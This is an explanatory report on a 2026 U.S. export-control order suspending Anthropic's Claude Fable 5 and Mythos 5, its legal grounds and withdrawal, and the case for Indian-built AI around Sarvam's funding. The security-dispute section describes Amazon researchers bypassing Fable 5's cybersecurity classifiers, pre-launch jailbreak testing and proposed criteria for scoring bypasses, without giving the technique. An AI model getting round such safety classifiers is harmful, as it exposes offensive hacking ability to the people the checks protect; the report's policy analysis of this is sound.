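# The U.S. order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the case for Indian-built AI around Sarvam's June 2026 funding

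## Background: Anthropic's models, their Indian market and Sarvam before June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two most advanced models of the San Francisco company Anthropic, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Three days later Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trains its own models in India, announced the first $234 million of a $300 million funding round. Press reports connected the two events, saying the order gave weight to what Sarvam's founders had long said about dependence on foreign AI. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder and the chief executive, had made the connection before the funding was announced, calling the ban "a good instigation" in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026).

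### How a frontier model reaches a user in India

Fable 5 is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its Indian customers have never had a copy of it. When a developer in Pune asks it to fix a bug, the request goes over the internet to computers that Anthropic owns or rents, which run the model and send back the answer. This is called API access, after the "application programming interface" through which one program calls another. At launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced. The Claude chat app works the same way, except that users pay for a subscription instead of paying per token. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as sellers of Fable 5, but their customers also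 send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

The customer therefore has only an account. Every request succeeds only if the provider's computers accept it, and the provider can refuse one user, one country or the whole world by changing its own settings. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was nearly 3 a.m. in India. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. It left its other models running, so Indian customers could still use them, including Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable.

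A customer who lost access to the model could not rebuild it. *Behold Mythos!*, a write-up of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training, plus a fairly small amount of code that runs them. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for others to download. Once a bank in Mumbai has a copy, it can keep using the model even if the developer takes down the page, goes bankrupt or is ordered by its government to withdraw it. Sarvam published its two largest models this way in March 2026.

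To run its own copy, the bank has to find the specialised chips (graphics processors, or GPUs), electricity and engineers, and the copy will not improve until somebody publishes a better one. The bank is protected from a cutoff only because it downloaded the model. A firm that uses an open-weight model through another company's API can also lose service overnight, although it can then switch to another host for the same model, which no Fable 5 customer could do.

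### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released them together on June 9, three days before the order.

Fable 5 was for general use. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screened users' requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which here means querying a model on a large scale to train a competitor on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously, so they caught some harmless requests, and that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. It wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the remaining sessions.

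Mythos 5 is the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme giving vetted organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work. They had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026 that cost more than twice as much. Anthropic also planned a variant for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

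So the classifiers separated the public product, Fable 5, from the restricted one, Mythos 5. Anyone who got a forbidden request past them would have something close to Mythos 5 for that request. This helps explain how a reported bypass could put an ordinary commercial service under an export control, a rule that normally governs sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. The split remained after the dispute. When Anthropic upgraded both models in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5.1 as on general sale and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners.

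Fable 5 was the model that mattered to most Indian customers, mainly for software. In a testimonial on Anthropic's launch page, the payments company Stripe said the model had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. India's IT services companies sell this kind of work to the rest of the world.

### How large the Indian market was

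A few numbers did most of the work in coverage of India's exposure, and they all go back to Anthropic.

The most precise figure is 5.8%, India's share of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The Wire presented it as current in June, but it comes from Anthropic's brief on India, which drew on 975,160 conversations worldwide between November 13 and 20, 2025. Those conversations took place seven months before the order and used older models. (The 58,098 Indian conversations in the sample are closer to 6%.) The sample covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it leaves out the API traffic through which Indian companies build Claude into their own products, where a sudden withdrawal would presumably do the most harm. An earlier edition of the same index put India's share higher, at 7.2% for September 2025, against 21.6% for the United States, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle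 East's *India Is Now Claude’s No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*. India's use may still have grown since then, if use in other countries grew faster.

When it opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai, which is consistent with the conversation counts. By June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling India "our second-largest market", without specifying Claude.ai, in the company's announcement of a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services. The conversation counts do not show whether India also ranks second in revenue.

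Anthropic also said in the February announcement that its run-rate revenue in India (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had doubled since October 2025, when it announced its expansion there. It gave no starting amount, so the figure shows rapid growth over about four months but almost nothing about the size of the business.

India's large population accounts for much of its high rank. Relative to its working-age population, India's use ranked 101st of 116 countries in the November data. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reported that India ranked 98th in the next edition, with use per person at 0.28 of the global baseline.

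Software tasks made up 45.2% of Indian use in Anthropic's brief, the highest share of any country, and just four places (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) produced over half of the conversations. Among the customers Anthropic named in February, Air India's developers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the start-up Emergent had built its whole product on Claude. Claude also had public uses, such as a WhatsApp helpline from the nonprofit Adalat AI that gives litigants updates on their court cases.

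A cut-off would therefore mainly affect the industry that earns India much of its export income, not most Indians. None of these figures measures dependence on Fable 5 itself, which had been on sale for three days.

### Sarvam before the round

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round* describes both as veterans of AI4Bharat, an Indian Institute of Technology Madras project that builds open-source AI for Indian languages. Kumar co-founded that project. Raghavan had earlier spent years as chief product manager and biometric architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). Their careers help explain why Sarvam is strong in speech and documents in Indian languages and why it aims for hundreds of millions of customers.

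Private investors had put $54 million into Sarvam by March 2026. The government also backed it. In April 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) picked Sarvam to build a model under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to fund computing capacity and Indian models. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) lists Sarvam as one of 12 organisations chosen and values the financial and computing support it received at ₹246.72 crore (about ₹2.5 billion, or $26 million at the exchange rate of June's funding deal). Sarvam trained the two models it presented in February 2026 on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, which the Indian firm Yotta Data Services supplied under the mission. According to Kumar, 30 to 40 people worked on the models, including a core group of about 15 for the language models.

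Sarvam had little revenue. Share.Market, a stockbroker's site, cited a filing by HCLTech, the IT services company that led the June round, which showed no revenue in the first financial year, ₹1.50 crore in the second and ₹45.10 crore, unaudited, in the year to March 2026. The latest figure is under $5 million, less than a fifth of the support the government had committed. The Indian market as a whole was also small. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's investors, told Business Today that Indian companies' spending on AI was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most.

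Sarvam's revenue came from selling voice agents and multilingual customer service to firms such as SBI Life Insurance and Tata Capital, work rather unlike what Indian programmers did with Claude. Raghavan saw the nearest opportunity in the field agents and sales staff of banks, insurers and telecom companies, many of whom work in regional languages. For the Aadhaar authority, Sarvam was to supply voice interaction and fraud alerts in ten languages. Before June 2026, Anthropic and Sarvam mostly sold different things to Indian customers, so someone who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 had probably not been choosing between it and Sarvam.

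Raghavan's warnings were well under way by then. In the March interview he said that India, without AI of its own, risked "technological colonisation".

### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

Sarvam calls itself a sovereign AI company, and nearly everyone who drew a lesson for India from the order used the term "sovereign AI". The term covers at least three different demands, and the order is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

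One demand is that data stay in the country. Mohapatra pointed out that banking and finance rules often require local data storage and domestic hosting, and The Next Web attributed part of HCLTech's motive to customers who were nervous about sending sensitive data through American clouds. Anthropic had just given such customers another reason to worry by keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days as a security measure. A foreign company can meet a local storage rule by renting servers in Mumbai, but those servers would not have helped on June 12, because the order applied according to the user's nationality, wherever that person was.

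Another demand is that a system keep running without a foreign government's consent. Defence is the extreme case, because some military systems have to work without an internet connection. The Aadhaar project partly meets this demand, since Sarvam's software was to run on the authority's own premises. So does the product Kumar offers in Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026), which lets enterprises "own and operate their own sovereign AI". This is the kind of sovereignty the order tested. It depends much less on where a model comes from than on who holds the copy. An executive quoted in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* therefore urged the government to move Indian organisations to smaller open-source models, including Chinese ones.

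The most ambitious demand is that Indians train the models themselves. Kumar told Business Today in March that Sarvam judged its progress by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive model it could develop in-house. Downloading a Chinese or American model does not provide that knowledge, and a country that only downloads depends on others continuing to release models. Training at home also lets the builder decide which languages and records go into the model. But an Indian model running on a foreign cloud can still be cut off like any other, and it may be less capable than the model it is meant to replace.

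The day after the funding announcement, Raghavan said that "compute, models and inference infrastructure need to be built in India" (Agarwal, 2026, *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*). Inference means running a finished model. In March he had said that India is not in the race to make advanced chips and will have to import them, perhaps for another five years. Chips already in Indian data centres will keep working whatever Washington decides, but it could restrict future shipments.

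## The June 12 order: what it restricted, on what legal ground, and how it ended

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such action. It gave federal agencies until August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, chiefly so that officials could check for dangerous hacking ability. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later quoted that passage against the administration. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new models before the framework was due, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's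 review of the episode, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, which included giving a foreign national access. Anthropic had no licence, so in practice the requirement was a ban. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* highlighted the threat of prosecution that came with it.

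### Why Americans lost the models too

The order targeted foreigners and took effect at once, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An account typically comes with an email address and a payment card, and neither proves nationality. A card issued in Dallas may belong to an Indian on a work visa. Anthropic faced possible criminal charges for mistakes, so it switched both models off for everyone.

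The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could use another model. Some did not have to switch manually, and some may not have known they had been using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that some business software automatically adopts the latest model, and advised companies to search their internal tools for hidden calls to the suspended models.

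HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic revised its privacy policy during the suspension so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. This change could matter more to India than the shutdown did. In June, American customers lost service along with Indian ones and had the same reason to want the order lifted. If Anthropic knows its users' nationalities, it could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners, and there would presumably be less pressure inside the United States to reverse it.

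### The security dispute

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported that its researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic accepts that they did, but the two sides disagree about how dangerous the finding was and how Anthropic responded when it learned of it.

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specifics. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a June 13 post, which Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reproduces. His account is second-hand and gives what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He said that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the bypass, and that officials then asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, which it refused to do.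 Sacks described the bypass as making a "cyber weapon" operable and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

The worry extends beyond the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with added safeguards. If one technique got past them, officials had reason to ask what the next might expose, and a foreign intelligence service would need only an account, not a copy of the model, to benefit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts much of the order's legal reasoning but grants that the fear of use by foreign military intelligence has a factual basis in the public record. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was blunter about Anthropic's own warnings, writing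 that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the remark on the night of the shutdown.

Anthropic replied on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It called the order a misunderstanding. Over the next two weeks it tested other models against the same report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

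This is good evidence on a narrow point. If a Chinese model can do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not keep that ability from them. But the tests come from the company with the most to lose, and they measure what Amazon's technique produced, not what a persistent attacker might have got out of the model next. On that wider question, Anthropic could cite thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts before launch by its own staff, the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. None of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden uses. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

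Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government intervenes. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison holds. The criteria are sensible, though the companies that drew them up would also be judged by them.

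The two sides give conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act, and the question remains unresolved. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick when officials first raised the problem, whether they had invited the company to fix it voluntarily, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

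Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute before the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The public evidence does not show whether the order was motivated by a real security concern, a grudge, or both.

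### The legal mechanism

The executive order of June 2 gave nobody the power to stop a release, but export law offered a quicker way to do so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

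New export rules ordinarily go through a public process, but BIS can bypass it by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for specified transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and HSF Kramer names Nvidia as a recent recipient. Commerce had used such letters many times, but never to cut off every foreign person from a product already on sale.

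Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used in, or diverted to, military intelligence work in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela but not India.

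Nearly every lawyer who wrote about the order remarked on the mismatch between its worldwide scope and the short list of countries. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented, though the firm accepted the underlying risk. The best argument for the order's breadth probably rests on the word "diverted", because a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Singapore or Mumbai and Anthropic might never know. But the same could be true of almost any online service, and the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the two models made possible, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

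### An Indian in Texas and an Indian in Pune

Suppose an Indian software company employs two Indian citizens, one in Austin on a work visa and one in Pune. On June 11, both use Fable 5 to fix bugs for the same American client.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. When the engineer in Pune uses the model, the model stays in the United States and only a request and an answer cross the border. The June 12 order treated this service as an export of the model, so Anthropic needed a licence to provide it.

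Export law applies to the engineer in Austin, even though she is already in the United States, because of the deemed-export rule. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the release legally counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Her country is India, so if giving her access to Fable 5 "releases" the model, Anthropic has exported it to India without anything leaving Texas.

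Under ordinary controls, releasing the technology to her might not require a licence. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* explain that a deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would need one, and plenty of technology can go to India without one. If she had permanent residence in the United Kingdom, BIS would treat a release to her as an export to the UK instead of India. Neither rule removed the need for a licence in June, because the letter required one for every country.

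The deemed-export rule does not cover U.S. citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee or asylum status. If the engineer in Austin had received a green card on June 11, the order would not have applied to her the next day, even with the same job, laptop and passport. In practice she would still have lost Fable 5, along with her American colleagues.

The letter required Anthropic, not either engineer, to get a licence. But Greenberg Traurig warned that employers might also have duties if their own systems passed foreign workers' requests to a controlled model. The company in the example could not have got around the order by having its Austin office relay questions from Pune.

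### Whether using a model is an export

Both halves of the example assume that a person who uses a model has in some sense received it. BIS had long taken the opposite view of software used over the internet. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided the supplier did not hand over technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

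The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The deemed-export rule covers only "technology" and source code, not object code, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches customers.

The government's most promising answer is that access slowly leaks the technology if a laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic would struggle to deny this, because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. The parallel is helpful but imperfect,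 since Anthropic itself says distillation already happens. However, the dispute that led to the order was about hacking, so distillation would be a new reason for it.

Rozenshtein suggested that export controls might apply to some of the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code, that code might itself be controlled technology, and sending it to Pune would then be a straightforward export. This theory covers only dangerous answers. To stop the engineer in Pune from fixing a payroll program, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick's letter did not use this theory, since it named the models rather than their outputs.

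Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power on which the letter relied. It would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators thought existing law fell short. The bill is evidence of a gap in the law, but not proof, because legislatures sometimes spell out powers that already exist. If it became law, India would lose one of the best legal arguments against a second cut-off.

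The four House members also asked whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control, and if not, why it thought it could skip them.

Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis "plausible" on June 15, a day before the text became public. It looks weaker in later commentary, though not equally weak for everyone the order covered. Export law fits best for the foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the model weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It fits worst for ordinary customers who use a model over the internet, and nearly all of the order's effect in India fell on them. The weak legal basis didn't help these customers at the time, because Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing.

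Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. According to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute, and that the model and its answers were arguably "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from control.

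Commerce withdrew the June 12 order a week after Legion sued, before any judge had ruled on whether the order was legal. The withdrawal left Legion with little to ask a court to stop, and the department remains free to use the same legal theory again.

### How the order ended

Talks lasted two weeks. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

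The first concession came on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days an Indian citizen employed by an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while an American student could not use Fable 5. Restoring the more dangerous model first makes sense if officials cared mainly about knowing who the users were, because a short list of infrastructure companies is much easier to vet than the general public.

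On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in the June 12 letter, writing that neither model now needed a licence for export or deemed export (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, under the withdrawal letter, Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

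Fable 5 came back on July 1 for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Anthropic had trained a new classifier and added it to the product. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because so much of India's Claude use is software work, Indian users probably had harmless requests flagged more often than most.

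Indian reports that Mythos 5 remained restricted after June 30 are consistent with Lutnick's statement, because Anthropic still limited access to the model after the export controls ended. The withdrawal covered both models, and from that day American export law no longer required a licence to give Mythos 5 to an Indian. But Anthropic had never sold Mythos 5 to the public. When it announced the return of both models, it had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with the U.S. government on access for other Project Glasswing members in the United States and abroad. An Indian bank that wanted Mythos 5 in July faced no published legal bar, but it needed Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic was consulting Washington before granting access.

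### How Washington has handled releases since June

On the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners instead of holding the open launch it had been planning. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reported that the company changed course at the White House's request, after consulting the president's science office and the national cyber director. OpenAI said publicly that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

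OpenAI's case was milder than Anthropic's for users abroad. Nobody lost a tool they had already built into their work; Indians and most Americans waited about 12 days. The case also required much less of the government. Commerce sent Anthropic a formal order, which a customer could challenge in court. OpenAI's limits came from a request, two weeks after the company had seen Anthropic lose its best products in an evening, and a request gives Indian or American customers very little to sue over.

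Critics on both sides of American politics concluded that the country now had a licensing system, though it denied having one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto involuntary regime as early as June 26. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described approvals to Politico as "opaque, almost vibes-based", as relayed by PYMNTS. The left-leaning Center for American Progress made the fullest case. It accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but objected that no statute, published standard or court constrained the president's decision.

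The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Indian agencies that want early access to a model for defensive work.

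"Licensing" accurately describes the incentives, though it may be too strong a word for two known interventions in June that both ended within weeks. HSF Kramer advised companies in Anthropic's position that cooperation may work faster than litigation. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to major models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

The most capable public models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies do business in India, so Indian developers can presumably buy access to these models, much as they could with Fable 5 on June 11. Like most Americans, they still have no access to the Mythos line.

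## Indian IT services firms, startups and developers during the suspension

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest exporter of IT services, writes and runs software for banks, insurers, airlines and public bodies around the world. Its partnership with Anthropic was a day old when the June 12 order arrived. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described the deal as "in limbo". The deal survived, and the suspension seems to have done Indian companies little harm, largely because of its timing. A longer restriction, or one that shut out only foreigners, would harm them much more.

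### The TCS and Infosys agreements

TCS committed to giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, about one in twelve of its staff, and to building Claude-based products for clients in regulated industries. Anthropic's examples were claims processing for insurers and lending advice for banks. Diligenta, a TCS business that handles life insurance and pensions in Britain, planned to use Claude to serve its more than 22 million policyholders. TCS's banking-software teams would write code with Claude Code. TCS iON, which conducts more than 75 million assessments a year across 1,500 Indian cities, would train and certify people in using Claude.

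The deal between TCS and Anthropic became public on Thursday, June 11, through a TCS press release (TCS, 2026) and Reuters' *India’s TCS partners with Anthropic to drive enterprise AI scaling* (2026). Anthropic (2026) dated its own announcement June 12, the day of the order.

TCS and Anthropic didn't put their partnership on hold. A week into the suspension, Tredger (2026) reported in *TCS, Anthropic partner to boost Claude adoption in SA* on their plans to expand the use of Claude in South Africa and other emerging markets. On July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back, TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told investors that the partnership gave the company 50,000 licences, a joint sales campaign and early access to Claude models. In TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), neither the executives nor the analysts mention the suspension.

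The agreement covers Claude in general, so TCS could have started distributing licences in June for the older models that Anthropic left running. The agreement's promise of early access to new models is the part most exposed to another order like the one in June. Most TCS staff are Indian, so that promise is worth little if Washington can bar foreign nationals from those models.

Infosys, the Bengaluru-based IT services company, had made its own agreement with Anthropic on February 17. It combines Claude and Claude Code with Topaz, Infosys's set of AI services and software, for clients in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and software development. Anthropic (2026) announced it as a way to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Infosys (2026) said the work would begin in telecommunications, with a centre devoted to Anthropic's models. The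 agreement came almost four months before Fable 5, so anything Infosys had built for clients by June was built almost entirely on models the order didn't cover.

### Why analysts expected little harm

Analysts who spoke to Business Today in the first days of the suspension expected no immediate disruption for Indian IT firms, because most partnerships were at an early stage. The firms were still training employees and helping clients turn trial projects into working systems. A brokerage analyst thought ongoing projects were safe but would not estimate the overall effect until it was clear how long the restriction would last, since many planned projects relied on early access to advanced models.

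*Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, takes the same view of companies generally. It says that many organisations had Fable 5 for internal testing but most had yet to build it into products or services in any meaningful way. Large companies usually take much longer than three days to approve a new model, let alone use it to handle insurance claims.

Many Indian firms also didn't need access to the suspended models. In Moneycontrol's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026), Prashant Yadav of the leadership consultancy Amrop India said the latest frontier models are not critical for the vast majority of current AI work. Gaurav Parab, an analyst at NelsonHall, said the restrictions were "not a major operational issue today". Iti Choudary of Everest Group was more pessimistic and predicted project delays, contract reviews and new risk assessments,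 but only for work that relied on the most advanced Claude models. Little work can have relied on those models by June 12.

These forecasts were all made within a few days of the shutdown, and the financial results published since then fit them. TCS's annualized revenue from AI services was $2.6 billion at the end of June, up 13.6% from a quarter earlier. *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported $3.1 billion for the end of September, which is a rise of about 19% in one quarter. An analyst on the July call noted that TCS had added less AI revenue in the June quarter than in the March one, and asked about the conflict in West Asia. Krithivasan replied that AI projects often last only a quarter or two, so revenue arrives unevenly.

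The figures are weak evidence about Claude in particular, because they include all of TCS's AI work, whichever model it uses, and the suspension took up less than three weeks of the June quarter. A few delayed Claude projects would not show up in them. The figures do rule out serious damage from the suspension to the AI business of India's largest IT firm.

The analysts were also reassured by the number of suppliers each firm had. TCS had partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Infosys and HCLTech worked with OpenAI, and Tech Mahindra and Wipro used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Having several suppliers protects a firm well against one company's technical failure or price rise, but much less well against an American export control, because all of these suppliers except Mistral are American. In the last days of June, an Indian firm that used both Anthropic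 and OpenAI could not buy the newest model from either.

### Teams of several nationalities

When Indian IT firms lost access to the models in June, their clients and competitors lost it too. The firms would be worse off if Anthropic used the nationality data it may now collect to block only foreigners.

Suppose TCS builds a claims system for an insurer in Ohio, using a new Claude model. The lead designer is an Indian citizen working in New Jersey on a visa. Most of the programmers are in Chennai, a team in Budapest covers part of the night, and a few American citizens work on site with the client. Then the Commerce Department reissues its June letter for the new model. The insurer's American staff can keep using the system, but most of the people who built it can't send it even a test request. If it wrongly rejects a claim overnight in Ohio, the engineer on duty in Chennai can't rerun the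 claim to find out why.

Flying her to Ohio wouldn't help, since she would still be an Indian citizen. TCS could replace her with an American citizen, but Indian firms win much of this work because engineers in India cost less. TCS could also keep the whole team on an older model that the order doesn't cover, as most firms probably would. The insurer might barely notice if the older model were only slightly worse, but a large gap would give it a reason to prefer a supplier with American staff or bring the work in-house.

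The rule would affect other foreigners too, so Anthropic would need a licence to serve Diligenta's British employees as well as the Indian engineers who support them. An analyst quoted by Business Today expected this to make customers more cautious about investing in AI tools, because a multinational might not be able to run the same model in all its locations.

Forrester pointed out that, to keep serving Americans under the order, Anthropic would have had to show that both it and its business customers could bar foreign nationals. Each customer's lawyers, personnel department and security staff would have had to agree on what citizenship data to collect and who could see it. Forrester considered checking citizenship far easier for a company's own workforce than for the general public, and a firm like TCS, which sponsors work visas, already holds much of the information. TCS could therefore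 carry out the check, but most of its staff would fail it.

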